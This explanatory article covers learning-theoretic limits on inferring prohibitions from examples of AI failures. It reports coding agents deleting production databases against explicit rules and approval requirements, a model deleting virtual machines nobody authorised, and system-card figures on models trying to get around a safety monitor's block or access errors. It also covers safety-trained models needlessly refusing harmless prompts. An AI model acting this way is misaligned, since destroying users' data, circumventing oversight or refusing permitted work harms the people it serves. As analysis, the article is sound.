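# How Much an AI System Can Learn About Forbidden Behavior from Examples of Failure

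## What it means to learn a prohibition from failures

Learning a prohibition from failures means working out what an AI system must not do from past cases in which it, or a system like it, did something wrong. A developer usually has only a handful of incidents but wants the system to avoid a whole category of behavior. Each incident belongs to the category but doesn't show where the category ends. What the system learns has to rule out forbidden acts that nobody has seen yet and still allow the much larger number of acceptable ones.

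Coding agents, which are language models that run commands on a computer for a user, have already produced records of this kind. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives, during a code freeze and against explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the production (live) database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). That agent had a written rule against running destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, writes Chandler (2026) in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating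 Guardrails*.

A developer who had only these two incidents and no written rule could infer a prohibition that is too broad or too narrow. "Never delete a production database" fits both incidents, but it would also stop an engineer from retiring an old database. A rule against deleting these two databases also fits and would protect only those two.

### The basic terms

The *forbidden set* is all the acts or outputs that the prohibition rules out, including those nobody has yet seen. A *failure* is an observed member of that set, labeled for the learner as forbidden. A *permitted example* is an observed act or output outside the set, labeled as permitted. The learner, which can be a program, a neural network or a person, uses examples to form a guess about the whole forbidden set.

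The guess can go wrong in two ways, and it can easily go wrong in both at once. *Under-forbidding* means allowing forbidden acts, as a learner does when it bans only the failures it was shown. *Over-forbidding* means banning permitted acts.

The last basic term is the *rule class*, the set of candidate prohibitions the learner chooses from. The rule class largely determines how the learner generalizes beyond the failures it has seen.

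### A world of sixteen acts

For example, an agent's file operations could be described by four yes/no features: whether the operation is irreversible, whether it touches another person's data, whether someone approved it, and whether it takes place in production. These features give 16 kinds of operation. Suppose the true rule forbids irreversible operations that nobody approved, regardless of whose data they touch or whether they take place in production. It then forbids 4 kinds and permits the other 12.

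Suppose the record contains two failures, both in production and without approval. In one, the agent permanently deleted its own user's file, and in the other, a colleague's. A learner that memorizes these failures bans two kinds of act, while one that finds the rule bans four, because the rule also covers the same deletions outside production, such as wiping the only copy of a colleague's draft on a test machine.

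A learner that has seen two of the four forbidden kinds of act cannot infer the other two from those failures if its rule class contains every possible set of acts. With 16 kinds of act, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 candidate prohibitions, and 16,384 of them are consistent with the two failures. These include every combination of forbidden and permitted for the 14 kinds the learner has not seen, so the failures give it no information about those kinds.

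A smaller class of rules changes this. Suppose each candidate rule requires each of the four features to be "yes", requires it to be "no", or ignores it, which gives 3⁴ = 81 rules. The two failures share three features (irreversible, unapproved, in production), so a rule that bans both can require any combination of those three and nothing else, which leaves 8 rules. These range from a rule that requires all three features, and so bans only the two kinds of action already on record, to one that requires none and bans everything.

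The learner next sees one permitted example, in which an agent with approval permanently deleted its user's file in production. This is a *near miss*, an example that differs in only a few respects from one on the other side of the boundary. Here the only difference is approval. The example eliminates every rule that ignores approval, leaving 4 of the 8. None of these 4 rules forbids an approved act, so the one example settles all 8 approved kinds of act. In the class of 65,536 candidates, it also halves the number of remaining rules, but it settles only the one kind of act it shows.

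People seem to expect a narrow class of rules before they see any violations. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues found in 2016 that participants needed only one example of a violation, in which someone intentionally caused an outcome, to infer a rule against causing that outcome but not against letting it happen. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (2017) proposes an explanation that doesn't require an innate bias. Most rules people encounter prohibit causing an outcome, so they learn to expect the same of new rules.

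What people assume about acts that no rule mentions also depends on how they were taught. In the experiments of *Unspoken Rules* (2018), participants who learned prohibitions inferred that everything else was allowed, while those who learned permissions inferred that everything else was forbidden. The first tendency weakened when an act was potentially harmful. A record that consists only of failures resembles teaching by prohibition, and a learner who infers from it that everything else is allowed is likely to forbid too little.

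OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) attributes the model's misbehavior in coding work partly to a similar default, in which the model treats actions as allowed unless someone has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited them. In one case, a user authorized the deletion of three virtual machines. The model could not find them, deleted the contents of three others without asking, and may have destroyed unsaved work. The similarity to the human experiments is only suggestive, because OpenAI does not trace the default to training on prohibitions and suspects that greater persistence at long tasks explains part of the increase in misbehavior over the previous model.

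### Why "positive" and "negative" change places

Papers on learning usually call an example positive if it belongs to the set the learner is trying to find, and negative if it does not. These labels can be confusing here because some papers try to learn the forbidden set and others the permitted set. A failure is a positive example in the first case and a negative example in the second. Similarly, a false positive in one case is a false negative in the other.

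| If the target is | A failure is | A permitted example is | A false positive is | A false negative is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the forbidden set | positive | negative | over-forbidding | under-forbidding |
| the permitted set | negative | positive | under-forbidding | over-forbidding |

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) take the set of correct statements as the learning target, so their negative examples are failures, namely statements that an expert has labeled incorrect. By contrast, *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (2026), a guide to a program that learns logical rules, uses a negative example to exclude a rule that is too broad. The program is learning which birds fly, and the example of a penguin, which must not fly, prevents it from adopting the rule "all birds fly". When the target is the set of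 forbidden behaviors, the counterpart of the penguin is a permitted example, like the approved deletion above that eliminated half of the remaining rules.

Both readings can appear in one paper. In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) give the learner strings from a true language and strings from a harmful language, and ask it for strings that are in the true language but not the harmful one. A harmful string is a member of the harmful language and, as they point out, a negative example of the safe language. Because the true and harmful languages may overlap, a string from the true language is not yet a permitted example, since it may later appear among the harmful strings.

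Confusing whether the learner's target is the forbidden set or the permitted set can reverse a guarantee. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model Valiant proposed in 1984, in which the learner must produce a hypothesis with no false positives but may miss a small share of the target. If the target is the forbidden set, the learner never bans a permitted act but may let some forbidden ones through. If the target is the permitted set, it never allows a forbidden act but may ban some harmless ones. A developer worried about deleted databases would want the second guarantee. The terms "failure" and "permitted example" avoid the confusion.

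### Imitating an example and penalizing it

In the sixteen-act world, a prohibition is a list of banned acts, but a language model contains no such list. It produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of the tokens chosen at each step. If "delete" has probability 0.3 after some request, and "permanently" has probability 0.5 after "delete", then the output "delete permanently" has probability 0.15. An agent's commands are also strings of tokens, so the same calculation applies to file operations.

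Whether a language model obeys a prohibition is a matter of degree, or depends on how obedience is defined. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) treats a trained model as a probability distribution over strings and uses a strict standard, under which the model is in error if it gives any probability to a string outside the target language. Real language models give some probability to nearly every string. In practice, evaluators count how often the forbidden output appears.

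Training can use an example in two ways. *Imitating* the example means raising the probability of that output, and *penalizing* it means lowering that probability. A training step that penalizes an example is a *penalty update*.

Suppose someone asks an agent to free some disk space, and the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to permanently deleting a folder without approval, 0.3 to asking first, and 0.2 to moving the folder to the trash. If the developer trains the model to imitate asking first, that option might rise to 0.7 while the other two shrink, so the developer has chosen where the probability goes. If the developer instead penalizes the deletion, its probability might fall to 0.1. The lost 0.4 must go to other actions, since probabilities add up to 1, but the failure doesn't determine which ones. It could go to asking first, or to overwriting the folder with blank data, which is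 equally irreversible and also unapproved.

Imitating the failure would teach the agent to delete folders. Developers can turn the failure into an example to imitate by keeping the request and writing a better response, often a refusal. In doing so, they add information that the failure did not contain.

A neural network computes all its outputs from the same parameters, so training it on one case also changes its outputs for other cases, mostly those it represents as similar. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a model repeatedly trained on harmful prompts paired with refusals also refuses other harmful prompts because they resemble the ones in training. Harmless prompts can also resemble the training prompts, so the model may refuse some of those too.

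### What would count as evidence of a general prohibition

Similarity can extend a ban to other forbidden acts or to permitted ones, so a test of generalization needs to check both. The learner should block held-out failures, which are forbidden cases that the developer kept out of training, and still allow permitted acts that look much like them. In the sixteen-act world, the held-out failures are the two forbidden kinds of act outside production. Each of the following bans fits the two failures in the record.

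| What the learner bans | Kinds banned | Held-out failures blocked (of 2) | Permitted kinds banned (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two recorded failures | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Irreversible and unapproved acts | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| All irreversible acts | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Everything in production | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Everything | 16 | 2 | 12 |

A test of what a learner has learned needs both held-out failures and permitted acts. With only held-out failures, a tester could not tell the true rule from a ban on everything, and with only permitted acts, a learner that had memorized its examples would get full marks. The ban on production forbids some permitted acts and also allows some forbidden ones, so a developer cannot fix it just by making it stricter or more lenient.

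A model can avoid forbidden outputs without learning to distinguish them from permitted ones. Kalavasis and colleagues give the theoretical example of a model that only outputs "I am a language model", which never states a falsehood but is useless. Real safety training produces milder versions of this problem. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful prompts raised their defense success rate above 90%, but their rejection rate for harmless prompts that looked harmful also rose past 20%. In a smaller model, the probability of refusing ordinary prompts reached about 10% during the early and middle phases of training. The defense success rate alone would not have shown these mistaken refusals.

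Researchers have also built tests of whether models do what they are allowed to do. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit that measures both needless refusals and harmful compliance, cites XSTest and OR-Bench, two collections of harmless prompts that contain risky-sounding words. OpenAI has comparable tests for agents. Its GPT-5.6 evaluations score whether a model finishes a difficult task without overwriting data it should have left alone, so an agent that does nothing fails. A separate evaluation checks whether agents ask for confirmation unnecessarily.

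How different the held-out cases are from the training cases matters as much as how many there are. A paraphrase of a known failure tests very little. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) controls this difference by having a language model rewrite cues from harmful training examples in three steps, from a light paraphrase to a bare statement of intent that omits several of the original details. The researchers can then see how needless refusals change with similarity. The same method could produce held-out failures that differ from the training failures by varying degrees.

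Another safeguard is to build the test after training, so that the model can't have been trained on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two such tests. In the first, a second model had just blocked an action as unsafe. Astra never tried to get around the block, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs. In the second, the obstacle was a warning or an access error in the work environment. Astra still looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

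OpenAI says that observing no failures does not establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere. If 300 independent trials produce no failures, for example, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, and that bound applies only to situations like those in the test.

### Theorems, training experiments and held-out tests

Theorems in the line of work from Gold in 1967 through Valiant can establish what no learner could do with a given kind of example, or what some learner could always do. Karbasi and colleagues, for instance, assume unlimited computing power and an endless supply of examples, so an impossibility result can't be attributed to weak hardware. But such a result applies only to a particular rule class, meaning a collection of candidate rules, and another class, perhaps the one a developer cares about, could still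 be easy to learn.

Experiments that train models on wrong answers, failed demonstrations or text marked as bad show how particular models behaved after training on particular data. If researchers change one part of the training and hold the rest fixed, they can also show how that part affected the model's behavior. These experiments cannot rule out that another method would work better. Held-out tests measure how far a trained prohibition generalizes, but only across the situations that the test designers thought to include.

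A theorem and an experiment can also seem to contradict each other when their learners had different information. *Failures-only learning*, in the strict sense, means learning a prohibition from failures without any permitted examples or *unlabeled behavior* (a record of ordinary acts that nobody has marked as forbidden or permitted). A language model trained on ten failures does not meet this definition, because its earlier training included an enormous amount of text about what people do, what they object to and why. It may need the ten failures only to pick out a rule it could already express.

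## What unlimited examples can and cannot settle

A developer who can't work out a rule from ten examples of failure may wonder whether ten more would help. Learning theorists address this by considering a learner that has every example of failure and unlimited time and computing power. If even this learner can't work out the rule, the problem is the kind of example rather than the number. Mark Gold set up the problem this way in 1967 to model learning a language from its sentences. His theory treats any set of strings as a language, so it also covers a set of forbidden outputs.

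### Gold's model

For prohibitions, the model is a game between a learner and an opponent.

1. Both players know the rule class, which may contain infinitely many candidate prohibitions.
2. The opponent secretly picks one candidate as the true rule.
3. At each step the opponent shows the learner one failure. The opponent chooses the order and may repeat failures, but every forbidden act must turn up at some step.
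4. After each failure the learner names one candidate. Nobody tells it whether the guess is right.

The learner succeeds if, from some step on, its guess is correct and never changes. The learner doesn't have to detect when it has reached that step. Gold called this *identification in the limit*.

No learner can succeed on some quite simple rule classes. Let a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on be all the deletions an agent could carry out without approval. One such class contains a rule for every finite list of these deletions, which bans exactly the deletions on that list. It also contains one infinite rule, A, which bans them all. The learner has to tell a general prohibition from a finite list of banned cases.

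Suppose some learner could identify every rule in this class. The opponent shows it a₁ repeatedly. If the true rule banned only a₁, this would be a complete record, so the learner must eventually guess {a₁}. The opponent then shows a₂ until the learner guesses {a₁, a₂}, which it must do for the same reason, and moves on to a₃. If this continues forever, the record contains every deletion, so the true rule is A. But the learner has guessed a finite list infinitely many times, so it never settles on A, which contradicts the assumption.

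A learner that always guesses A gets every finite list wrong. If it instead guesses only the failures it has seen so far, it gets every finite list right but gets A wrong. The proof shows that no strategy gets both A and every finite list right.

Labeled examples of both permitted and forbidden acts solve the problem. The opponent now has to show every act and label each correctly. The learner guesses A, the general prohibition, until it sees a permitted deletion, which rules A out. From then on it guesses the list of failures seen so far. If A is the true rule, no permitted deletion ever appears, so the learner's guess stays correct. If the true rule is a finite list, some deletion outside the list is eventually labeled permitted, and the guess is correct once the learner has seen that deletion and every failure on the list.

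The same holds for any class of rules that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates this theorem, which is due to Gold. The learner follows the first rule on the list that agrees with every label so far. A wrong rule disagrees with the true one about at least one act, and the learner eventually sees that act with its label. Only finitely many rules come before the true one, so the learner eventually gets past them all.

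### Angluin's tell-tale condition

In 1980 Dana Angluin showed exactly which classes of rules a learner can identify from only one kind of example. Each rule in the class must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of acts it bans that no narrower rule in the class bans in full. A narrower rule is one that bans only part of what the first rule bans. Once the learner has seen the whole tell-tale, it can guess the rule without risk of banning too much, because the examples have ruled out every narrower candidate.

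Limits on money transfers pass this test. Suppose that, for every whole number n from 1 up, rule n bans transfers of n dollars or more. A single failure, a transfer of exactly n dollars, is a tell-tale for rule n, because any rule in the class that bans it also bans every larger transfer. The learner only has to guess that the ban starts at the smallest forbidden transfer it has seen.

The class of finite lists plus A fails, because any finite set of deletions is itself one of the lists, and that list bans less than A. A class with far fewer rules can also fail. Suppose a customer asks a company to stop writing. The rule for the company's agent could be to wait n days before writing again, for any whole number n, or never to write again. Each finite waiting period has a tell-tale, which is a failure on its last day. The permanent ban has none, because any finite set of failures also fits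 some finite waiting period. If the developer could rule out the permanent ban in advance, the class would become identifiable, because the learner could guess that the waiting period ends on the latest forbidden day it has seen.

### Producing members without knowing the boundary

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) kept Gold's game but changed the learner's task. At each step the learner outputs a string it has not yet seen, instead of naming the language. It succeeds if, from some step on, every output belongs to the true language. They proved that some algorithm can do this for any numbered list of infinite languages, including lists for which identification is impossible.

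Their example uses integers instead of strings. The candidates are evenly spaced sequences, some of which run upward from a starting point while others run forever in both directions. The learner can't identify the language because the next number might be lower than any it has seen, so it can never be sure whether the sequence has a starting point. But once it has seen 5 and 9, it knows that 13, 17 and 21 belong too, because every candidate that contains the first two numbers contains the others.

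In harder collections, no unseen string belongs to every surviving candidate, so the learner has to risk outputting a wrong string. At step t, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method looks at the first t candidates and discards those that lack a string already shown. It calls a survivor *critical* if it is contained in every earlier survivor, and it outputs a new string from the last critical candidate on the list. The true language eventually becomes critical and stays so, because each earlier candidate that doesn't contain the whole true language is discarded once a string it lacks is shown. Any critical candidate further down the list is then a subset of the true language, so its strings are safe to use. The learner may lose breadth, however, by drawing on a thinner and thinner part of the language.

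How much this helps with a prohibition depends on whether the learner gets examples of failures or of permitted behavior. From failures, it learns to produce new forbidden acts. These would be useful to a tester, but they can't define a ban, because the method tends to settle on a set that is too small and leaves out some forbidden acts. From permitted examples, it eventually learns to act acceptably, though perhaps only in a narrow range of ways, without ever learning where the forbidden set begins.

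### What failures alone achieve

A learner with only failures can do something similar if it errs in the opposite direction. It has a numbered list of candidate prohibitions, R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on. We assume that the true rule is on the list and that each candidate permits infinitely many acts. The learner always follows the first rule on the list that bans every failure it has seen.

Suppose the true rule is R₇. If any of the six rules before it allows a forbidden act, that act will eventually appear as a failure, and the learner will drop the rule for good. After at most six changes, the learner reaches a rule it never drops. This rule must ban every forbidden act, or some failure would still refute it. So it is either R₇ or an earlier rule that bans everything R₇ bans and more.

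From then on, the learner never allows a forbidden act. It also never runs out of things to do, because its rule leaves infinitely many permitted acts open. But it may go on forbidding some permitted acts forever, since no example of failure can show that a ban is too broad.

How strict the learner ends up depends on the order of the list. Suppose the list for the customer's request begins with waiting periods of one, two, three and four days, followed by the permanent ban and then all the longer periods. If the true period is three days, the learner finds it exactly. If it is 30 days, the learner jumps to the permanent ban when it first sees a failure from day 5 or later, and it never writes to that customer again, even after the 30 days have passed. Moving the permanent ban further down the list would let the learner find some of the longer periods, but infinitely many would still come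 after the ban.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that the same strategy fails for generation, because a learner stuck on a language that is too large may keep producing strings that don't belong to the true one. For a prohibition, a learner stuck on too large a set errs on the safe side, because the set still includes everything that is actually forbidden.

The assumption that every candidate permits infinitely many acts is essential. Without it, the first candidate on the list could ban everything, making the learner safe but useless from the start. Even with it, the permitted acts may not be worth doing.

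The assumption with the worst practical consequences comes from Gold's game. It is that every forbidden act must eventually happen, and someone must notice and record it. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) states the usual version, in which the opponent commits to showing the complete set and no false examples. Relying on this assumption is very dangerous for an agent that can delete production databases, because the learner gives up a lax rule only after the failure that refutes it.

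The learner needs only one failure to refute each lax rule ahead of the true one, so six at most in the example, but nobody knows in advance which failures those are. If a type of failure never enters the record, because it is rare or well hidden or because no one would be left to record it, the learner may never discard a rule that allows it. A developer could write hypothetical failures instead of waiting for real ones, but the record would then cover only what the developer thought of. And if someone wrongly records a permitted act as a failure, the learner discards the true rule and never returns to it.

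### Detecting errors

Karbasi and colleagues use Gold's model to ask whether an automatic detector can tell if a language model hallucinates, meaning that it produces false statements. The detector is given a list of candidate sets of correct statements, one of which is the true set. It receives the correct statements one at a time, and it can check whether any given statement is among the language model's possible outputs. It must eventually settle on the right yes/no answer to whether the language model ever produces a statement outside the true set.

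They prove that detecting hallucinations from correct statements alone is possible exactly when the detector could identify the true set from them, which rules it out for most collections of candidate sets. The proof turns any working detector into an identifier, which gives the detector each candidate set as if it were a model's output. If a candidate contains false statements, the detector eventually flags it as hallucinating. A candidate that lacks a correct statement is ruled out when that statement appears among the examples. Eventually, the first candidate that passes both tests is the true set.

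One of their illustrations is mistaken, though the theorem doesn't depend on it. They say that no detector exists for this collection of languages: all the positive whole numbers, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3, and so on. But the collection passes Angluin's test, with the number i as the tell-tale for the multiples of i. A learner can identify the language by guessing the multiples of the smallest number it has seen, so their theorem implies that a detector exists.

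Detection becomes possible for every numbered collection when the detector receives every statement with a correct label, true or false. Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback, where a model learns from people's judgments which of its outputs are bad. Their proof gives that conclusion only limited support. The detector in it keeps a list of the statements labeled false and flags the model when one of them is among its outputs. It ignores the statements labeled true and infers nothing about statements it hasn't seen. It works only because every false statement eventually gets a label, which is the same strong assumption as before. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labeled errors a detector would need.

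### Avoiding a harmful language

Anastasopoulos and colleagues study a learner that must produce new strings from a true language while avoiding a harmful one. They call the strings it may use the safe language. They prove that even with examples from both languages, no learner can always identify the safe language or always generate from it. This seems to conflict with Gold's theorem on labeled examples, so the definitions matter.

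In Gold's labeled version, the record covers every act. Here, a string that belongs to neither language never appears, so the learner may see only some of the strings outside the safe language. Anastasopoulos and colleagues give this partial coverage as the main reason harmful examples don't make identification easier.

Their own proof suggests a different reason. In the cases where the learner fails, the true language contains every integer, so examples from it carry no information about what is safe. The harmful language consists of zero, the positive even numbers, and either all the negative numbers or only those down to some limit. Since every integer is in the true language, every unsafe integer is harmful, and the learner eventually sees each of them marked as harmful. But it never gets a permitted example to confirm that a particular negative number is safe. The same ambiguity arises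 with the customer who may have asked for a pause or for permanent silence.

Generation is hard for another reason. The learner must eventually produce only safe strings if the safe language is infinite, or output a special symbol meaning "nothing safe to say" if it is finite or empty. Anastasopoulos and colleagues require the symbol because producing something harmful when no safe output exists would be unacceptable.

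A simplified version of the argument shows how the duty leads the learner to fail. Let the true language be all positive whole numbers. The harmful language contains either every number or all the even numbers plus the odd numbers up to some limit. If there is a limit, the learner must eventually produce odd numbers above it. The opponent waits for such a number, raises the limit past it, and waits again. If the learner stops producing these numbers, the opponent leaves the limit where it is, and the learner has failed because infinitely many safe numbers remain. If the learner never stops, the opponent keeps raising the limit forever. Every number is then harmful, and the learner should have fallen silent.

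This case is easy without the duty to stay silent, because the learner can always output an odd number larger than any it has seen. If there is a limit, these outputs will eventually all be safe, and if there isn't, no output counts as an error.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues also give a second proof of hardness, which uses a safe generator to compare candidate languages and so identify the true one. They claim that this works even without the duty to stay silent. But the proof assumes a single step after which the generator is right about every pair of languages in the collection, whereas the definition guarantees only that each pair has its own such step. With infinitely many pairs, there may be no step after which the generator is right about all of them. The argument with the rising limit doesn't have this gap, but it needs the duty to stay silent.

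They also describe a case in which safe generation is always possible. Every candidate harmful language must leave infinitely many strings of every candidate true language safe, which is the same kind of assumption that made failures-only learning work above. The learner uses Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method to pick a cautiously small candidate for the true language. It also picks a cautiously large candidate for the harmful language, which can be the first one that the failures have not ruled out. Any string that is in the small candidate and outside the large one is safe.

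Safe generation is also possible when the true and harmful languages share only finitely many strings, because the learner eventually sees every shared string as a harmful example and never repeats a string it has seen. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that a narrow definition of harm is easier to enforce, while an overly broad one can make safe generation impossible.

### Pairs known only to differ

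Sometimes a developer knows that exactly one of two acts broke the rule but not which one. Li and colleagues study learners that see only such pairs. Each pair contains one act inside the target set and one outside it, in no particular order, and every member of the target set must appear in some pair. A comparison that identifies the better of two outputs carries more information than such a pair.

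Hiding the direction can remove a lot of information. If one candidate rule bans a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and another bans b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, with no act in common, then a single failure is enough to identify the true rule. But the pairs {a₁, b₁}, {a₂, b₂} and so on fit both rules, no matter how many the learner sees.

Li and colleagues prove that a learner can identify the target from pairs exactly when the class meets two conditions. The learner must be able to identify the target from positive examples alone, and if neither of two candidates contains the other, the two must overlap and together cover every act. Prohibitions will rarely meet the covering condition because, for any two plausible rules, most acts are harmless under both.

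For example, one rule might forbid permanent deletions without approval, and another might forbid permanent deletions in production. An opponent can pair an unapproved production deletion, which breaks both rules, with reading a file, which breaks neither. The opponent can also pair an unapproved deletion on a test machine, which breaks only the first rule, with an approved deletion in production, which breaks only the second. Under either rule, exactly one act in each pair is forbidden. The opponent can vary the files to build an endless record of such pairs that never distinguishes the two rules.

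A more helpful pair would distinguish the rules at once. If the two acts are production deletions that differ only in approval, the rule about production forbids both, so it can't be the true rule. This near miss eliminates that rule even though nobody has said which deletion was the failure. But Li and colleagues' result is about what the learner can count on when someone else picks the pairs.

Pairs are more useful than single examples when exactly one command is forbidden and the target is the set of permitted commands. Every correct pair contains the forbidden command, so two different pairs are enough to reveal it. After just one pair, the learner can already act safely by avoiding both of its commands. A few wrong pairs don't stop the learner from eventually identifying the forbidden command, because only finitely many pairs lack it, while the number lacking any other command keeps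 growing. With single examples of permitted commands, the possibility of even one error can prevent the learner from identifying the forbidden command. A record that lists every command would fit every candidate rule, since any entry could be the wrong one.

### What "in the limit" leaves out

A learner that succeeds in the limit may do so after ten examples or ten billion, and it gets no signal when it has succeeded. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that the number of examples needed may have no upper bound, even with just two languages, one containing every string and the other only strings of even length. An opponent can show even-length strings for as long as it likes, and the learner cannot determine from them which language is the true one.

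The outlook for generation is better in theory. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for any finite collection of infinite languages, a learner can generate correctly after a fixed number of distinct examples, regardless of which language is the true one or what order the examples come in. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Language Generation in the Limit*, found that this number can be far too large to be practical.

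The trouble comes from languages that share a large but finite number of strings. For example, two languages might use the same alphabet of ten numbered symbols. In the first, each odd-numbered symbol appears at most once and each even-numbered symbol at least once. In the second, the conditions are swapped. Both languages are infinite, but a string in both must contain each symbol exactly once, so they share exactly 10! = 3,628,800 strings. If the opponent shows the learner all of these and nothing else, any new string the learner produces is outside at least one of the languages, and that one may be the true language. So more than 3.6 million examples can fail to show a learner which of two rules is the true one, even when each rule can be stated in one sentence.

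Richer classes of languages can require far more examples. Regular languages are those that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize. For three such machines with ten states each and an alphabet of two symbols, the general upper bound that Arenas and colleagues prove is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ examples. They also show that some families of regular languages need numbers that grow almost as fast as the bound. For context-free languages, which can also describe nested structures such as matching brackets, no algorithm can compute a sufficient number even for two languages, because it would also solve the halting problem, the provably unsolvable task of deciding whether any given program ever stops.

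These are worst cases, and Arenas and colleagues point out that generation may still be efficient in practice if the languages models encounter have only small finite overlaps. Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, looked for a structure that would reduce the number of examples needed, and studied machines that can stay in a state but never return to one they have left. With three languages, ten states and two symbols, as before, their upper bound is 2²⁸, or about 268 million examples.

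Wrong examples raise the bound only slightly in this setting. Each one adds at most the number of languages in the collection, so 100 of them would add at most 300 examples here. If the learner can ask once whether a string of its choice belongs to the target, and gets a truthful answer, Butoi and Cotterell's bound falls from 2²⁸ to 2¹⁹, or about 524,000. A learner that otherwise sees only failures could use such a question to ask whether some act is forbidden, and the answer "no" would give it a permitted example.

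## How many failures suffice when the learner sees nothing else

Gold's model can't give the number of failures needed, because its learner must be exactly right and an opponent can show the examples in any order. In Valiant's model, the learner's guess can be slightly wrong, and the failures are drawn at random instead of being chosen by an opponent. Each draw is independent and comes from a fixed distribution over the forbidden acts, so common kinds of failure tend to appear more often than rare ones. The learner doesn't know the distribution, and the guarantee must hold for every possible one.

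Two small numbers define how reliable the learner must be. The *error parameter*, ε, is the share of future failures, drawn from the same distribution as the examples, that the learned prohibition may miss. The *confidence parameter*, δ, is the allowed chance that an unlucky sample makes it miss more. With both at 0.05, the learner must have at least a 95% chance of producing a prohibition that catches at least 95% of future failures. Valiant's learner may never forbid a permitted act, so it can err only by allowing acts it should forbid.

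### The smallest rule that fits

In the sixteen-act world, a simple algorithm for "and" rules meets this standard. The learner starts by banning only the first failure, so its rule requires all four features to match. Whenever a later failure differs in some feature, the learner drops that feature from the rule. Its rule is always the narrowest in the class that bans every failure so far.

Suppose again that the true rule forbids irreversible operations that nobody approved. Three failures could lead the learner to it as follows.

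| Failure | Features the rule now requires | Kinds banned |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes its own user's file in production | irreversible, own user's data, unapproved, production | 1 |
| Deletes a colleague's file in production | irreversible, unapproved, production | 2 |
| Deletes its own user's file on a test machine | irreversible, unapproved | 4 |

If the second failure had been deleting a colleague's file on a test machine, the learner would have dropped both irrelevant features at once and found the rule after two failures. A hundred failures would not have been enough if all of them had happened in production, because the learner would have kept "in production" in the rule.

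The learner never bans behavior that the true rule allows. Every failure meets all of the true rule's requirements, so the learner never drops any of them, and any extra requirements it keeps only make its ban narrower.

The algorithm works because this class always has a smallest rule that fits. If two "and" rules both ban some act, then some "and" rule bans exactly the acts that both of them ban. Theorists call a class with this property *intersection-closed*. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) lists other examples, including boxes, which set a range for each of several measurements. If a rule bans payments within some range of amounts and some range of hours, the learner picks the smallest box that contains all the failures.

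Even in an intersection-closed class, the smallest rule that fits the observed failures may forbid nothing beyond them. For example, the class of all possible prohibitions is intersection-closed, and its smallest fitting rule is the list of failures itself.

### Five hundred failures for twenty features

A short calculation shows how many random failures are enough when the rule class is finite. Take any rule that misses more than a share ε of failures. The chance that it bans one random failure is less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it bans all m failures in the record is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). If the class contains |H| rules, the chance that any such rule fits the whole record is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

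m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With 20 yes/no features there are 3²⁰ "and" rules, or about 3.5 billion. The natural logarithm of that number is 22.0. If ε and δ are both 0.05, then ln(1/δ) is 3.0, and m = (22.0 + 3.0) / 0.05, or about 500 failures.

The number of failures needed depends heavily on the rule class. Twenty features describe about a million kinds of act, and a learner that considered every possible set of those kinds would need more than 14 million failures by the same formula. Adding another 20 features to the "and" rules would require only about 440 more failures. With the original 20 features, lowering ε from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the number needed for "and" rules by 50, to about 25,000.

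The formula gives a number of failures that is always enough, but fewer may do. The first failure shows the only value the rule could require for each feature. That leaves 2²⁰ candidate rules, and repeating the calculation with those gives about 340 failures. Someone who knew the rule could teach it with two failures that differ in every irrelevant feature. The formula's figure of 500 is so much higher mostly because it assumes the failures are drawn at random.

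The calculation covers only under-forbidding. It holds for any rule that fits the record, including a ban on everything, which never misses a failure. The learner avoids over-forbidding only by choosing the smallest rule that fits, so a guarantee against over-forbidding requires that a smallest rule exist.

### Rare kinds of failure

Five hundred failures can easily leave out an important case. If 1 failure in 1,000 happens outside production, the chance that 500 random failures include none from outside production is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. A learner that saw none would keep "in production" in its rule and allow every unapproved, irreversible deletion on a test machine. It would need about 3,000 failures for a 95% chance of seeing at least one from outside production.

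This outcome is consistent with the guarantee because the learner misses 1 failure in 1,000, far below the 5% limit set by ε. But ε limits only the share of failures missed, regardless of how much harm each one does, and the rare kind may be the one that destroys the only backup. The guarantee also covers only failures from the original distribution. If the developer later moves the agent to test machines, the share of failures that the rule misses could rise from 0.1% to 100%.

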